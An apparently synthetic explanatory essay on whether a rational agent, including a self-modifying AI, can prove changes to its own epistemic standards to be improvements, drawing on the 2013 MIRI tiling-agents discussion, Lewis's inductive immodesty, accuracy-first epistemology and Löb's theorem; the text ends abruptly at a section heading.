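# Can a rational agent improve its own epistemic standards, and must it be inconsistent to do so?

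## What exactly is claimed, and where did the claim come from?

In philosophy and AI theory, an agent is anything that forms beliefs about the world and acts on them, such as a person, a committee, or possibly a program. Its epistemic standards are the rules that determine what it believes, and how strongly, given any body of evidence. Someone who trusts the latest measurement has different standards from someone who averages the last ten, even when they reach the same belief. Philosophers usually express strength of belief as a credence, a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

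Agents change their beliefs all the time. Changing their epistemic standards is rarer and odder, because they have to evaluate the change using the standards they already have. The puzzle is sharpest for agents capable of self-modification, the deliberate rewriting of the procedures by which they reason or decide. The resulting agent is called the successor. The term also covers a separate agent that the first one builds, since in both cases one reasoner has to decide whether to hand over control to another.

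A theory or a set of beliefs is consistent if no contradiction follows from it. Consistent beliefs can still be false, such as the belief that the Moon is made of cheese, but inconsistency is serious because in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement. The counterpart of consistency for credences is coherence, which means obeying the laws of probability. For example, a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it will not is incoherent, because the two must add up to 1.

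### The exchange of June 2013

The claim that a rational agent cannot prove its own standards worth changing, in the form discussed here, began in a comment thread. On 6 June 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the safety of advanced AI, announced a draft paper written with Marcello Herreshoff. Yudkowsky (2013) explained in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* that the paper dealt with agents that approve the construction of highly similar successors with similar goals, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. According to the reference page *Tiling Agents*, the agent must be able to prove formally that the conclusions of any later agent will be true. Löb's theorem, a result about what a theory can prove about its own proofs, creates a problem for this requirement known as the Löbian obstacle.

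Yudkowsky wanted proofs because small risks add up. He had in mind something like a billion successive self-modifications. If each carried an independent one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63 per cent. Unlike a statistical test, a proof from true axioms adds no new risk at each step. One participant in the thread disagreed, pointing out that failure chances of 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on add up to less than 2 per cent, however long the series runs.

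Nick Beckstead, a program officer at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy Project (Soares 2016), doubted that the Löbian obstacle would matter in practice. He asked for concrete examples of self-modifications that would run into it. He also asked why the people who eventually build advanced AI would not deal with it anyway, given that evolution had produced humans who seem to manage.

Beckstead explained that he saw no Löbian issue in an agent proving that better arms would raise its expected utility, meaning the probability-weighted average of how well things turn out by its goals. He saw none in proving the same of faster computers, tighter data compression, more efficient search algorithms or even better "mid-level statistical techniques". The issue seemed relevant to him only where an agent wants to argue that one set of *fundamental* epistemic standards is better than another.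 He guessed that an agent with "minimally decent" fundamental standards cannot prove that altering them would be an improvement. His intuition was that "you can only do that when you have an inconsistent agent", and it was unclear to him how Löb's theorem would bear on such an agent.

Together, the remarks form a dilemma. If the agent is consistent, the proof that Löb's theorem might block was never available. If the agent is inconsistent, Löb's theorem is not its main problem. Beckstead gave no argument for either half, and openly called one a guess and the other an intuition.

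Paul Christiano, who had worked on the results at a MIRI workshop, wrote the main replies to Beckstead in the comments on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. He thought Beckstead was understating the problem. The aim of the research was to find conditions under which an agent can believe that its own operation will lead to good outcomes. Christiano argued that a reasonably sane agent needs that belief even if it doesn't plan to rewrite anything and doesn't act only on proofs. This is a fair answer on the value of the research, but it doesn't address the guess about fundamental standards.

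Yudkowsky defined self-modification as directly editing one's own low-level algorithms by a high-level deliberative process, which excludes changing one's diet in order to think better. Beckstead declined to argue about the word and gave two examples of improving one's own thinking that raise no Löbian problem. In the first, he works with a computer to predict the weather, treats the computer and his brain as a single entity, and makes basic changes to the computer because he expects the pair to forecast better. In the second, people adopt new mental habits and convince themselves that the habits are an improvement. Some of these habits are derivative, such as avoiding a certain action when feeling a certain emotion. Others are more basic, such as trying to reason explicitly by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. If Yudkowsky's answer was that neither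 example involves direct editing of low-level algorithms, Beckstead wanted to know why direct editing should be special.

The definition does not settle this question, because Yudkowsky's restriction is about how a change is made, while Beckstead's distinction is about what changes. An agent could edit its lowest-level code directly and only speed up a sorting routine. A drug or a persuasive book could change a person's ideas about what counts as evidence.

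### Where the tools stop

A forecaster announces a probability of rain each morning. She first replaces her software with a program that takes ten minutes instead of two hours. When she runs both programs on last year's data, the forecasts match exactly. She now reaches her forecasts sooner, but what she believes on given evidence has not changed.

Next she replaces her statistical method. The old method forecasts the long-run frequency of rain, 0.3, every day. The new one uses pressure charts. She judges methods by average squared error, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none), averaged over the days. In a ten-day trial it rains on three days. The old method scores (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.21. The new method forecasts 0.8 on four days, three of them wet, and 0.1 on six days, all dry, so it scores (3 × 0.04 + 0.64 + 6 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.082.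 Lower is better, so she switches. Her beliefs about tomorrow may now be very different from what they would have been, but she compared the two methods by the rule she started with. This is the sort of thing Beckstead meant by a mid-level technique.

Then a colleague suggests replacing the rule itself and judging a method by its worst single miss instead of its average squared error. On the same ten days, the old method's worst miss is 0.7 and the new method's is 0.8, on the day of the false alarm, so the proposed rule would send her back to announcing 0.3 every morning. Each rule is a blunder by the other's standard. The proposed rule picks the method with an average squared error of 0.21 over the one with 0.082, and her present rule picks a method that was once wrong by 0.8. Ten more days of weather may change which method wins under either rule, but she will not learn from them which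 rule to use.

If she doesn't judge her squared-error rule by any further standard, it is one of her fundamental standards, the ones by which she judges all her other methods. But she may have picked squared error because she wants to keep farmers' losses down, and she may be able to check which rule does that. In that case the rule is a tool, and her fundamental standards are the ones she ultimately uses to judge it. Whether a standard is fundamental depends on the role it plays for an agent, so we can't tell from the rule's content.

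This is one source of dispute about the line, since a real forecaster may have no idea where her checking stops. Another is learning, because a graduate student in machine learning objected under Yudkowsky's post that pretty much any form of learning is self-modification, which would make it odd to treat the subject as special. But epistemic standards, by definition, cover every possible body of evidence, so an agent that revises its beliefs as evidence arrives is following its standards. Another participant said the kind of agent worth having can foresee that new evidence will improve its decisions or, more optimistically, can notice that it isn't revising its beliefs in quite the right way and should make a slight change. Only the slight change would alter the agent's standards. A change to fundamental standards is what Beckstead guessed a decent agent could never prove to be an improvement.

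The line is harder to find in programs. A Turing machine, the mathematician's idealised computer, has a fixed table of rules and a tape of data it can change, just as a pocket calculator changes its memory but never its rules. But a universal Turing machine reads another machine's rule table off its own tape, so data at one level are rules at the next. Participants in the thread tried to say which such machines modify themselves "in a deeper sense" and found that they could always redescribe one kind as another by adding a layer of emulation. One of them imagined an AI with a frozen thinking algorithm and a changeable database of beliefs that influence how the algorithm behaves. If the database can change that behaviour enough, the frozen part determines very little, and nobody could locate the AI's standards by checking which lines of code are locked.

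There is also a practical difficulty. *A system which needs a protected epistemic layer sounds suspiciously like a system that can't tile* discusses a two-level picture in which an agent keeps its practical concerns away from its beliefs. But the agent needs those concerns to decide what is important to predict and how much processing power to use. Any channel that lets them influence its beliefs could also let a determined agent feed itself false beliefs. The forecaster's new software was harmless only because its output matched the old program's. If it had saved time by calculating less carefully, switching tools would have changed what she believed.

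The distinction is still useful. Beckstead's guess applies whenever an agent uses a rule to evaluate that same rule, and the forecaster's third change shows that such cases are easy to construct.

### Two claims, and a third that Beckstead did not make

Beckstead's two sentences make different claims. The no-proof claim is that an agent whose fundamental standards are minimally decent cannot prove that changing them would be an improvement. The inconsistency claim is that only an inconsistent agent can prove this. If minimal decency requires consistency, the inconsistency claim implies the no-proof claim. The converse does not hold, because an agent could be consistent without having minimally decent standards. For example, an agent whose rule is to expect the opposite of what past evidence supports might have no contradictory beliefs. If it could prove that another rule would serve it better,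 the inconsistency claim would be false, but the no-proof claim would be unaffected.

Whether the no-proof claim is true depends largely on what "minimally decent" means, and Beckstead did not define it. If it means "has standards that no provable change would improve", the claim is true by definition. If inconsistent agents can be minimally decent, the claim is false, at least for agents that accept everything that follows from their beliefs in classical logic, because an inconsistent agent of that kind can prove anything. "Inconsistent" is also ambiguous. It might mean that the agent's theory contains a contradiction or that its credences are incoherent, and incoherent credences alone do not let an agent prove every statement.

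The inconsistency claim also has a weak and a strong form. The weak form, which is Beckstead's, is that only an inconsistent agent could prove that a change to its fundamental standards would be an improvement. Such an agent can prove this trivially, but it can just as easily prove that the same change would be a catastrophe, so its proof is no reason to do anything. The strong form is that a change of fundamental standards is justified only by an inconsistency in the old ones. Beckstead did not write that, and it does not follow from what he wrote without two further premises, that nothing short of proof can justify a change and that the inconsistency itself supplies the reason for changing. The second premise has some appeal, since a forecaster who notices that she has given 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain has cause to revise something. The first is much more doubtful, because people revise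 their methods on less than proof every day. If a consistent agent can ever reasonably do so at the fundamental level, the strong form is false, but the weak form is unaffected.

### What "improvement" can mean

Beckstead used the word "prove", which in a debate about formal logic means to derive something from the agent's axioms. In ordinary speech, an improvement is usually something that does better on average, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. The forecaster's new statistical method seems to be an improvement of this kind, even though it missed by 0.8 on the day of the false alarm, when the old method would have missed by only 0.3. A stricter sense requires the change to be better in every possible case. Her faster program meets this requirement because it produces the same forecast sooner, whatever the weather does.

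An agent could prove that a change is better on average or that it is better in every case. It could also try to prove what the tiling research requires, that everything its successor concludes will be true. Beckstead spoke of proving more expected utility when he discussed tools, but for fundamental standards he spoke only of an improvement, without saying how to measure it. The omission matters because an average requires probabilities, and the agent's only probabilities come from the standards under review.

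The answer depends on what "improve" means. If it means being more accurate on average, a coherent agent judging by its own credences and the usual measures of accuracy won't expect any other set of credences to do better, though it may if the change would bring new evidence or more computing power. If it means being more accurate in every case, incoherent credences can be improved but coherent ones can't. For example, a forecaster who assigns 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain can change both to 0.5 and lower their total squared error from 0.52 to 0.50 whether or not it rains. If the agent must prove that its successor's conclusions will all be true, Löb's theorem blocks the straightforward route for a consistent agent whose successor reasons as strongly as it does, while an inconsistent agent can prove this trivially because it can prove anything.

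## Why does a coherent agent rate its own standards above the alternatives?

A forecaster who judges every method by average squared error has only that rule to use when someone asks her to judge the rule itself. The philosopher David Lewis gave the classic statement of this problem in his 1971 paper *Immodest Inductive Methods*. He imagined a person looking for an inductive method to trust. "Inductive method" was his term for a set of epistemic standards.

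The person wants the method whose estimates will be most accurate. She can't check this directly, because she would have to know the true values, and then she wouldn't need estimates. She can only pick the method with the highest estimated accuracy, but she needs a method to make that estimate too. Lewis compared her to a shopper choosing among consumer magazines that also rank consumer magazines. The shopper has to decide which magazine's rankings to trust before she can use them to choose a magazine.

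In Lewis's terms, method C recommends method D if C's estimate of D's accuracy is at least as high as its estimate for any rival. C is immodest if it recommends itself. Suppose an agent trusts a method that is not immodest. By that method's own estimates, some rival is more accurate, so if she trusts it and wants accuracy, she should replace it. If the replacement isn't immodest either, she should switch again, until she reaches a method that is. Lewis therefore called immodesty "a necessary condition for stable trust". He did not think it was sufficient, since a crystal-gazer can consult her ball and conclude that crystal-gazing is reliable.

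### Carnap's methods and the trouble with λ = 0

If every method is immodest, requiring immodesty won't help anyone choose. Lewis wanted to know how selective the requirement is, and he tried it on a family of methods that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had studied in 1952. Each has a number λ (lambda), which measures its caution in learning from experience. Suppose things come in k kinds, and s_i of the s things observed so far belong to kind i. The λ-method's credence that the next thing will be of kind i is

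(s_i + λ/k) / (s + λ).

In effect, the method adds λ imaginary observations to the real ones, divided equally among the kinds, and uses each kind's share of the total as its credence. With two kinds of day, wet and dry, λ = 2 adds one imaginary wet day and one imaginary dry day. If three of the last ten days were wet, the credence in rain tomorrow is (3 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 0.33. The table compares four values of λ.

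| Record so far | λ = 0 | λ = 2 | λ = 10 | λ infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 wet days out of 10 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 1 wet day out of 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

To score these methods, Lewis borrowed a measure from Carnap. It takes samples of some fixed size, uses the method to estimate from each sample how common each kind is in the whole universe, and averages the squared errors. Lewis showed that the λ-method that comes out best by another method's estimate has the value

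(1 − E) / (E − 1/k),

where E is the judging method's estimate of the sum of the squared proportions of the kinds.

Suppose someone trusts λ = 2 in a universe of ten days, none of which anyone has observed. The sum of the squared proportions equals the chance that two days drawn at random with replacement match. The same day is drawn twice with probability 0.1, and under λ = 2 two different days match with probability 2/3. So E is 0.1 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.7, and the recommended value is 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5. Someone who trusts λ = 2 should therefore move to λ = 1.5. But repeating the calculation from λ = 1.5 gives about 1.17, then about 0.95, and the sequence continues down towards 0, the only value the calculation leaves unchanged. In a universe of a thousand days, the calculation for λ = 2 gives 1.994, so λ = 2 still fails the test, though only narrowly.

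Lewis proved that exactly one λ-method is immodest on any complete description of a sample. Immodesty could therefore be used to choose among λ-methods, but the method it selects is λ = 0 whenever the sample is empty or contains only one kind of thing. After one wet day, λ = 0 makes the forecaster certain that the next day will be wet. With no data, it makes her certain that any two days will be alike. If only immodest λ-methods are adequate, and λ = 0 is unreasonable, she is left with no adequate method. Lewis called this a worse scepticism than the usual kind, because there are good reasons against every method, not merely no good reason for any.

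David Lewis would not give up the demand for immodesty, because he thought trust would be unstable without it. He considered looking beyond the λ-methods, but preferred to reject Carnap's measure of accuracy, which Carnap had used but not argued for.

According to Lewis's *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (1974), Stephen Spielman proposed changing the measure of accuracy in 1972 so that estimates of a method's accuracy ignore how it would do in circumstances the evidence already rules out. Spielman proved that every λ-method is then immodest on any evidence. Lewis had considered a similar change in 1971 and concluded that it wouldn't help someone who has no evidence. Spielman's version removes the paradox, but immodesty no longer helps in choosing a method, since λ = 2 and λ = 10, for example, are both immodest. Because this change increases the number of immodest methods from one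 to infinitely many, whether a method is immodest depends partly on how accuracy is measured.

### Elga's toasters

Lewis thought a method that recommends a rival is a bad one to trust. In *How to disagree about how to disagree* (in Feldman and Warfield's collection *Disagreement*, 2010), Elga argued that such a method is incoherent if it is fundamental in the sense that mattered to Beckstead in 2013.

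According to conciliatory views, you should move at least part of the way towards the opinion of a friend whose judgment you respect. If the friend rejects conciliatory views, then by those same views you should move away from them. Elga illustrates the problem by imagining that *Consumer Reports* recommends buying only toaster X, while *Smart Shopper* recommends buying only toaster Y. If *Consumer Reports* also recommends following *Smart Shopper*, no reader can follow all of the advice in *Consumer Reports*.

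Elga then applied the example to inductive methods, adapting an argument by Hartry Field. Suppose method M prescribes belief state X for someone who sees lightning and then a rainbow, and method N prescribes an incompatible state Y. If M also prescribes switching to N after the lightning, it prescribes both X and Y for the same experience. Elga concluded that a consistent fundamental method must be "dogmatic with respect to its own correctness". He imagined a reader complaining that *Consumer Reports* has ranked itself first for 28 years, and the editors replying that they can't present their toaster advice as good while calling contrary advice better.

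The conflict disappears if M prescribes Y for lightning followed by a rainbow, because M and N then agree about that experience. But then someone who "switches" to N after the lightning is still following M. Elga's argument therefore allows any change that a method already provides for. It rules out adopting standards that contradict the agent's present ones about the same evidence, which is what changing fundamental standards would require.

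Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, found a missing step in Elga's argument that conciliatory rules lead to contradiction. Suppose a philosopher would have a credence of 0.9 in some theory based on the arguments alone, but a conciliatory rule lowers it to 0.52 because her colleagues disagree. She then learns that they reject the conciliatory rule too, so the rule tells her to become less confident in the rule itself. She can obey it completely by doubting the rule while keeping her credence in the theory at 0.52. To get a contradiction, Elga needs a further principle that doubts about a rule should reduce its influence on one's other beliefs.

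Christensen thought conciliatory philosophers could not escape Elga's argument by denying that principle, because it is also their reason for being conciliatory. They reduce their confidence in a theory because they suspect they have misjudged the arguments for it. He objected instead that Elga's argument proves too much. If you have thought about a complex question for ten minutes, and then learn that many smarter people have studied it at length and independently and unanimously reached the opposite answer, you should become less confident. That very modest rule also requires you to doubt the rule itself if enough smart people reject it, so Elga's argument would rule it out too.

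Elga's argument also faces difficulty because it assumes that evidence can make it rational to reject a correct rule, and that someone who rationally rejects a rule ought to stop following it. The first assumption fails if the requirements of rationality are fixed and nobody can rationally be wrong about them, since nobody could then rationally reject the correct rule. If the requirements instead change to fit whatever a person rationally believes about them, there was no fixed rule for the argument to refute.

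Elga's solution was to be conciliatory about everything except the right way to respond to disagreement. Christensen accepted that this exception isn't arbitrary, but he was uneasy about it because the reasoning that leads someone to it is ordinary, fallible philosophical reasoning, and it is odd for her to be certain that she got it right. He preferred to say that ideals of rationality can conflict. A thinker ought to take evidence of her own mistakes seriously and to keep her beliefs in line with her opinions about what the evidence supports, but sometimes she can't fully do both. Even if one rule gave the best response to every possible situation, the best response might include some doubt about that rule. On this view, the most rational credences will sometimes be incoherent, for example when an expert logician wrongly tells someone that her proof of a logical truth is mistaken.

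Christensen's reply reduces the dogmatism but barely affects the no-proof claim. A thinker who gives her fundamental rule a credence of 0.8 admits that it may be wrong, but this doesn't give her a better rule or a proof that another rule is better.

### The price of someone else's credence

With credences, arithmetic can do the work of the toasters. Suppose the forecaster's credence in rain is p, and she considers announcing, and really adopting, some other credence q. Her penalty, by squared error, is (1 − q)² if it rains and q² if it doesn't. She weights these by her own probabilities:

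p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The term p(1 − p) comes from her uncertainty about the weather, and she can't reduce it by choosing q. The term (q − p)² is how much worse she expects to score with credence q than with her own credence p. It is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so she rates her own credence as the best one to have.

If the forecaster's credence p is 0.7, she expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for keeping it and 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22 for switching to q = 0.6. A colleague whose credence is 0.6 does the same calculation and expects a penalty of 0.24 for his own credence and 0.25 for hers. Both calculations are correct, and each person prefers to keep their own credence. If it rains on 60 per cent of such days in the long run, the colleague will do better, but the forecaster has no access to that fact except through her credences. Self-recommendation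 therefore can't show which of the two is the better forecaster.

An accuracy measure is strictly proper if every coherent set of credences has a better expected score, by its own probabilities, than any alternative. Squared error has this property, as the calculation above proves for a single proposition. Strict propriety also gives the no-proof claim its clearest support. A coherent agent that uses a strictly proper measure, and can do the algebra, can prove that no other specified set of credences has a better expected score. If it could also prove that some alternative has a better one, it would have proved a contradiction, so a consistent agent can't prove this kind of improvement. The argument doesn't cover incoherent credences, because for each incoherent set some coherent alternative is more accurate however the world turns out.

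Whether a coherent agent rates her own credences above the alternatives depends on how she measures inaccuracy. Suppose the forecaster's penalty is the distance between her credence and the outcome instead of the square of that distance. If her credence in rain is p = 0.7, she expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for keeping it. She expects a penalty of only 0.3, the probability that it stays dry, for becoming certain of rain. Moving from 0.7 to 1 is therefore a provable improvement by this measure, even though her credences were coherent. Once she is certain, she has no reason to move again, because she then expects a penalty of 0.

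If a measure of accuracy lets a coherent agent recommend rival standards over its own, most people would blame the measure, and defenders of the no-proof claim can add that nobody with minimally decent standards would use it. But if they rule the measure out because it allows such recommendations, they assume part of what they want to show. In *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, Schoenfield (2017) assumes strict propriety, a condition that excludes such measures, because the accuracy argument she examines needs it, and she refers readers to other authors for its motivation.

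The calculation also holds p fixed while q varies. That is reasonable for rain, which doesn't depend on what anyone believes, but less so for a diver whose chance of a clean dive equals her confidence that she will make one. If she is 0.7 confident, she expects a penalty of 0.21, but if she could make herself certain, the dive would be sure to succeed and the penalty would be 0. She is coherent and uses squared error, yet she can show that a different credence would be more accurate. Carr (2019) observes in *A modesty proposal* that no accuracy measure is strictly proper once we count the effects of adopting a credence, including its effects on the truth of beliefs about one's own credences. The usual proofs treat credences as abstract objects that can be scored in any possible world, whether or not the agent holds them there. An agent that rewrites itself will hold the credences it chooses,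 so it can't always ignore the effects of adopting them.

### Why look at the barometer?

The forecaster can expect her present credences to beat every alternative and still want to change them by learning something. Suppose her credence in rain is 0.3 and she can look at a barometer. She thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the barometer is falling, which would raise her credence in rain to 0.6, and a 0.6 chance that it is steady, which would lower her credence to 0.1. These numbers are consistent with her present credence, because 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3.

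If she doesn't look at the barometer and stays at 0.3, her expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If she looks, then moves to 0.6 if it is falling and 0.1 if it isn't, her expected penalty is 0.4 × 0.24 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.15. If she adopts 0.6 without looking, it is 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.30. So moving from 0.3 to 0.6 is worthwhile in response to a falling barometer, but harmful without that evidence.

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before it acts, as long as it will respond by its own rule for learning. Such an agent expects to gain if the evidence might change what it does. The forecaster's case is an example, where the decision is what credence to announce. She expects to gain from the barometer because she can already interpret each reading by her present standards. Those standards support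 both consulting the barometer and responding to it as she does, and they stay the same afterwards.

Carr attributes the difference to what the agent is choosing between. The forecaster's calculation of p(1 − p) + (q − p)² compared fixed credences. A plan such as "0.6 if the barometer is falling, 0.1 if it is steady" is what Carr calls a credal gamble, because the credence she ends up with depends on how the world is. Strict propriety doesn't imply that a fixed credence beats every gamble. The gamble "1 if it rains, 0 if it doesn't" has the lowest possible expected penalty, 0, but the forecaster can't carry it out because she can't see tomorrow's weather.

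The same reasoning applies to deference. Suppose only her colleague can see the barometer, and he started with the same credences and will respond to the reading as she would. She expects a penalty of 0.15 for whatever credence he reaches and 0.21 for her own, so she expects to do better by adopting his, even before she knows what it is. By her own standards, she rates him above herself because he has more evidence. An agent can therefore prove that a successor that knows more will be more accurate, without proving any fault in its own standards.

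### The best rule for learning

The forecaster's plan for the barometer follows conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule for learning. On receiving evidence E, the agent sets its new credence in each proposition to its old credence in that proposition given E, which is the old credence in both together divided by the old credence in E. In *Justifying conditionalisation*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) proved that this rule has better expected accuracy than any other available rule if the accuracy measure is strictly proper and the agent knows that exactly one of a fixed set of possible pieces of evidence is true and that it will learn that one. A rule is available only if it prescribes the same credences whenever the evidence is the same, which excludes the plan of believing whatever is true.

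The proof repeats the calculation for p and q for each possible piece of evidence. On days when the barometer is falling, the forecaster's old credences give rain a probability of 0.6, so any other credence adds the square of its distance from 0.6 to her expected penalty. A rule that moves her to 0.8 on those days has a total expected penalty of 0.4 × (0.24 + 0.04) + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.166, compared with 0.15 for conditionalization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* states the result for one piece of evidence at a time and for any measure that meets the propriety condition. As Schoenfield notes, Greaves and Wallace also proved a version that does not assume strict propriety, which allows the agent to conditionalize and then move to whatever credences the conditionalized ones recommend. Under the plain-distance penalty, a forecaster who sees a falling barometer would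 conditionalize to 0.6 and then move to 1.

Schoenfield's own result concerns agents who may be unsure what they will learn. Greaves and Wallace's theorem requires the agent to be certain that it will learn a piece of evidence if and only if that evidence is true, a condition that often fails. In Schoenfield's example, she turns on the radio and perhaps learns that it is raining in Singapore. It might be raining there even if the radio doesn't report it. If the evidence is instead that the radio reported rain, static might drown out the report. If it is that she had the experience of hearing the report, she might fail to notice details of the experience, such as the announcer's slight pause before "Singapore". To save the condition, one would have to claim both that rational people are certain in advance that they will notice every such detail and that they never simply learn about the world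 outside their heads.

She proved that, without this condition, the rule with the best expected accuracy is to conditionalize on the proposition that one has *learned* E instead of on E itself. These two methods can give different answers. Suppose a listener's credences are 0.5 that Singapore is dry, 0.25 that it has light rain and 0.25 that it has heavy rain. The listener thinks the radio always reports heavy rain, reports light rain half the time and never reports rain when it is dry. The report tells her only that it is raining. If she conditionalizes on rain, her credence in heavy rain becomes 0.5. If she conditionalizes on having learned of rain, it becomes 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.125), or about 0.67, because heavy rain is more likely to be reported. Judged by her credences before the broadcast, the expected penalty in cases where she hears the report is 0.25 if she adopts a credence of 0.5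 and about 0.22 if she adopts 0.67.

This complicates the no-proof claim. The listener may always have followed the textbook rule and had credences that obeyed the laws of probability, yet she can now prove that another rule has better expected accuracy. The forecaster who overreacts to falling barometers can prove this of her own rule too. Neither has contradictory beliefs. Elga would presumably say that the forecaster is giving herself incompatible advice, since her rule prescribes 0.8 for a falling barometer and her present credences support 0.6. But this conflict is between a plan and the credences she uses to evaluate it, which is not inconsistency or incoherence in the usual sense.

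A defender of Beckstead could reply that a rule for learning is not fundamental, because these agents judge it by their present credences and their accuracy measure. The no-proof claim would then cover only the credences and the measure. Alternatively, the defender could say that an agent with the wrong rule for learning is not minimally decent. But then even lifelong conditionalizers may fall short of minimal decency, and the claim would not cover those who do.

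### Doubting one's own rationality

Carr's main objection is that these results leave no room for a rational agent to wonder whether it is rational. In one of her examples, Jane has a credence of 0.5 in some hypothesis. A reliable friend tells her that someone has almost certainly drugged her tea. The drug makes people's credences too high or too low for their evidence, and nobody can detect it by introspection. In fact nobody drugged her, and her credence is exactly right, but she still ought to be unsure whether it is. Carr uses "modesty" for the view that ideally rational agents can be unsure of their own rationality.

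An agent can be modest in Carr's sense and immodest in Lewis's. Jane has no more reason to think her credence is too high than too low. Suppose she thinks the drug may have moved it to 0.5 from either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal probability. By her present credence, moving to either number has an expected penalty of 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29, compared with 0.25 for staying at 0.5. So she doubts that 0.5 is the rational credence but still expects it to do better than any particular replacement. An agent may therefore have serious and reasonable doubts about its standards even if it can't prove that they need changing.

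However, the theory behind the accuracy results seems to rule out such doubts in an ideal agent. This theory, accuracy-first epistemology, is an attempt to derive all the norms of rational belief from the pursuit of accuracy. Carr assumes that an ideally rational agent knows the correct accuracy measure and the correct rule for choosing by it. Such an agent can work out which starting credences are rational and how to update them, so it has no doubts left about either. For example, Richard Pettigrew argues that an agent with no evidence should choose the credences whose worst possible accuracy score is best, which means spreading its credence equally over the basic possibilities. An ideal agent who knew this rule was right could deduce that its starting credences were correct.

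Schoenfield's result conflicts with doubts about one's own evidence. Carr discusses the philosopher Timothy Williamson's example of a clock with no marks on its face. When the clock reads 4:21, Jane can see only that it reads 4:20, 4:21 or 4:22. If she conditionalizes on that, she gives each reading a credence of 1/3. But at 4:20 or 4:22 her evidence would have been slightly different, so she is also 2/3 confident that her evidence is not what it actually is. Under Schoenfield's rule, she must instead conditionalize on having received exactly this evidence, which happens only at 4:21. She would then have to be certain that the clock reads 4:21, even though she can't distinguish that reading from 4:20 or 4:22 at a glance.

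Carr blames the way Greaves and Wallace set up the choice. They score an agent's possible credences even in worlds where it doesn't hold them, but they build the evidence it actually receives in each world into the structure of the problem. She thinks this difference in treatment is unmotivated, and she sketches an alternative that treats the world and the agent's evidence as separate coordinates. On one version, Jane ends up with a credence of 1/3 that her evidence is what it is, as she intuitively should. Carr offers the alternative as a proof of concept and leaves open how to interpret it. She also allows that any theory of this kind may be unable to accommodate an agent's doubts about its fundamental standards, meaning its starting credences and rules for updating, and she suggests that this may turn out to be a reason to reject the theory.

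## Can an agent that relies on proof certify a better system of proof?

The forecaster could calculate how well she expected her credences to do. An agent whose fundamental standards are a system of proof believes all and only what it can derive from its axioms. But if this agent is consistent, it can't prove that its system is consistent, and so it can't prove this of any system that adds to it. Beckstead's inconsistency claim becomes a theorem for this agent, but only about changes that add to its system.

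### What a theory can prove about itself

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), which has axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers, plus the principle of induction. By induction, if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every whole number has it. Proofs are strings of symbols, so logicians can encode them as numbers. PA can then express claims about what PA proves as claims about numbers.

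Let T be a theory, and write □A for the statement, in T's own language, that T proves A. A theory that proves 0 = 1 proves everything, so "T is consistent" comes down to "T does not prove 0 = 1":

Con(T) = ¬□(0 = 1).

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, of 1931, states that if T is consistent, then T does not prove Con(T). It applies to every theory that contains enough arithmetic, as PA does, and whose axioms a computer could list. The symbol □ also has to behave as provability should:

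- If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- T proves □A → □□A.

In 1955 Martin Löb proved a stronger result under the same conditions:

if T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

T can prove "if T proves A, then A is true" only when T proves A. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where A is 0 = 1. The statement □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to Con(T), so if T proves Con(T), it also proves 0 = 1.

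Löb's proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Suppose T proves □A → A. Gödel's numbering lets us construct a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → A. In effect, L means "if T proves this sentence, then A".

1. T proves L → (□L → A), and therefore □L → (□□L → □A).
2. T also proves □L → □□L, so it proves □L → □A.
3. Since T proves □A → A, it now proves □L → A.
4. But □L → A is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and therefore □L. With line 3, it proves A.

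### Certifying a stronger theory

Suppose an agent relies on proofs in a theory T and is considering a theory T′, which has all of T's axioms and some more. Suppose also that T proves Con(T′), the statement that T′ is consistent. Every proof in T is also a proof in T′, and T can prove this, because this only requires checking that the axioms of T′ include those of T. So T proves that if T′ is consistent, T is too. Since T also proves Con(T′), it proves Con(T), and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem T is inconsistent.

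A proof that T′ is sound would have the same result, because a sound theory doesn't prove 0 = 1 and is therefore consistent. So an agent can prove that an extension of its theory is sound, or even just consistent, only if the agent is inconsistent. Beckstead's intuition about inconsistent agents is correct for changes of this kind because of Löb's and Gödel's theorems, although he couldn't see how Löb's theorem would bear on it.

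The argument also covers a successor that uses T itself, since T includes its own axioms. By Löb's theorem, T can't prove □A → A for even a single statement A unless it already proves A. So the agent can accept in advance its successor's conclusion on a particular matter, such as whether a bridge will hold, only if it could have reached that conclusion by itself.

### The agent that acts only on proofs

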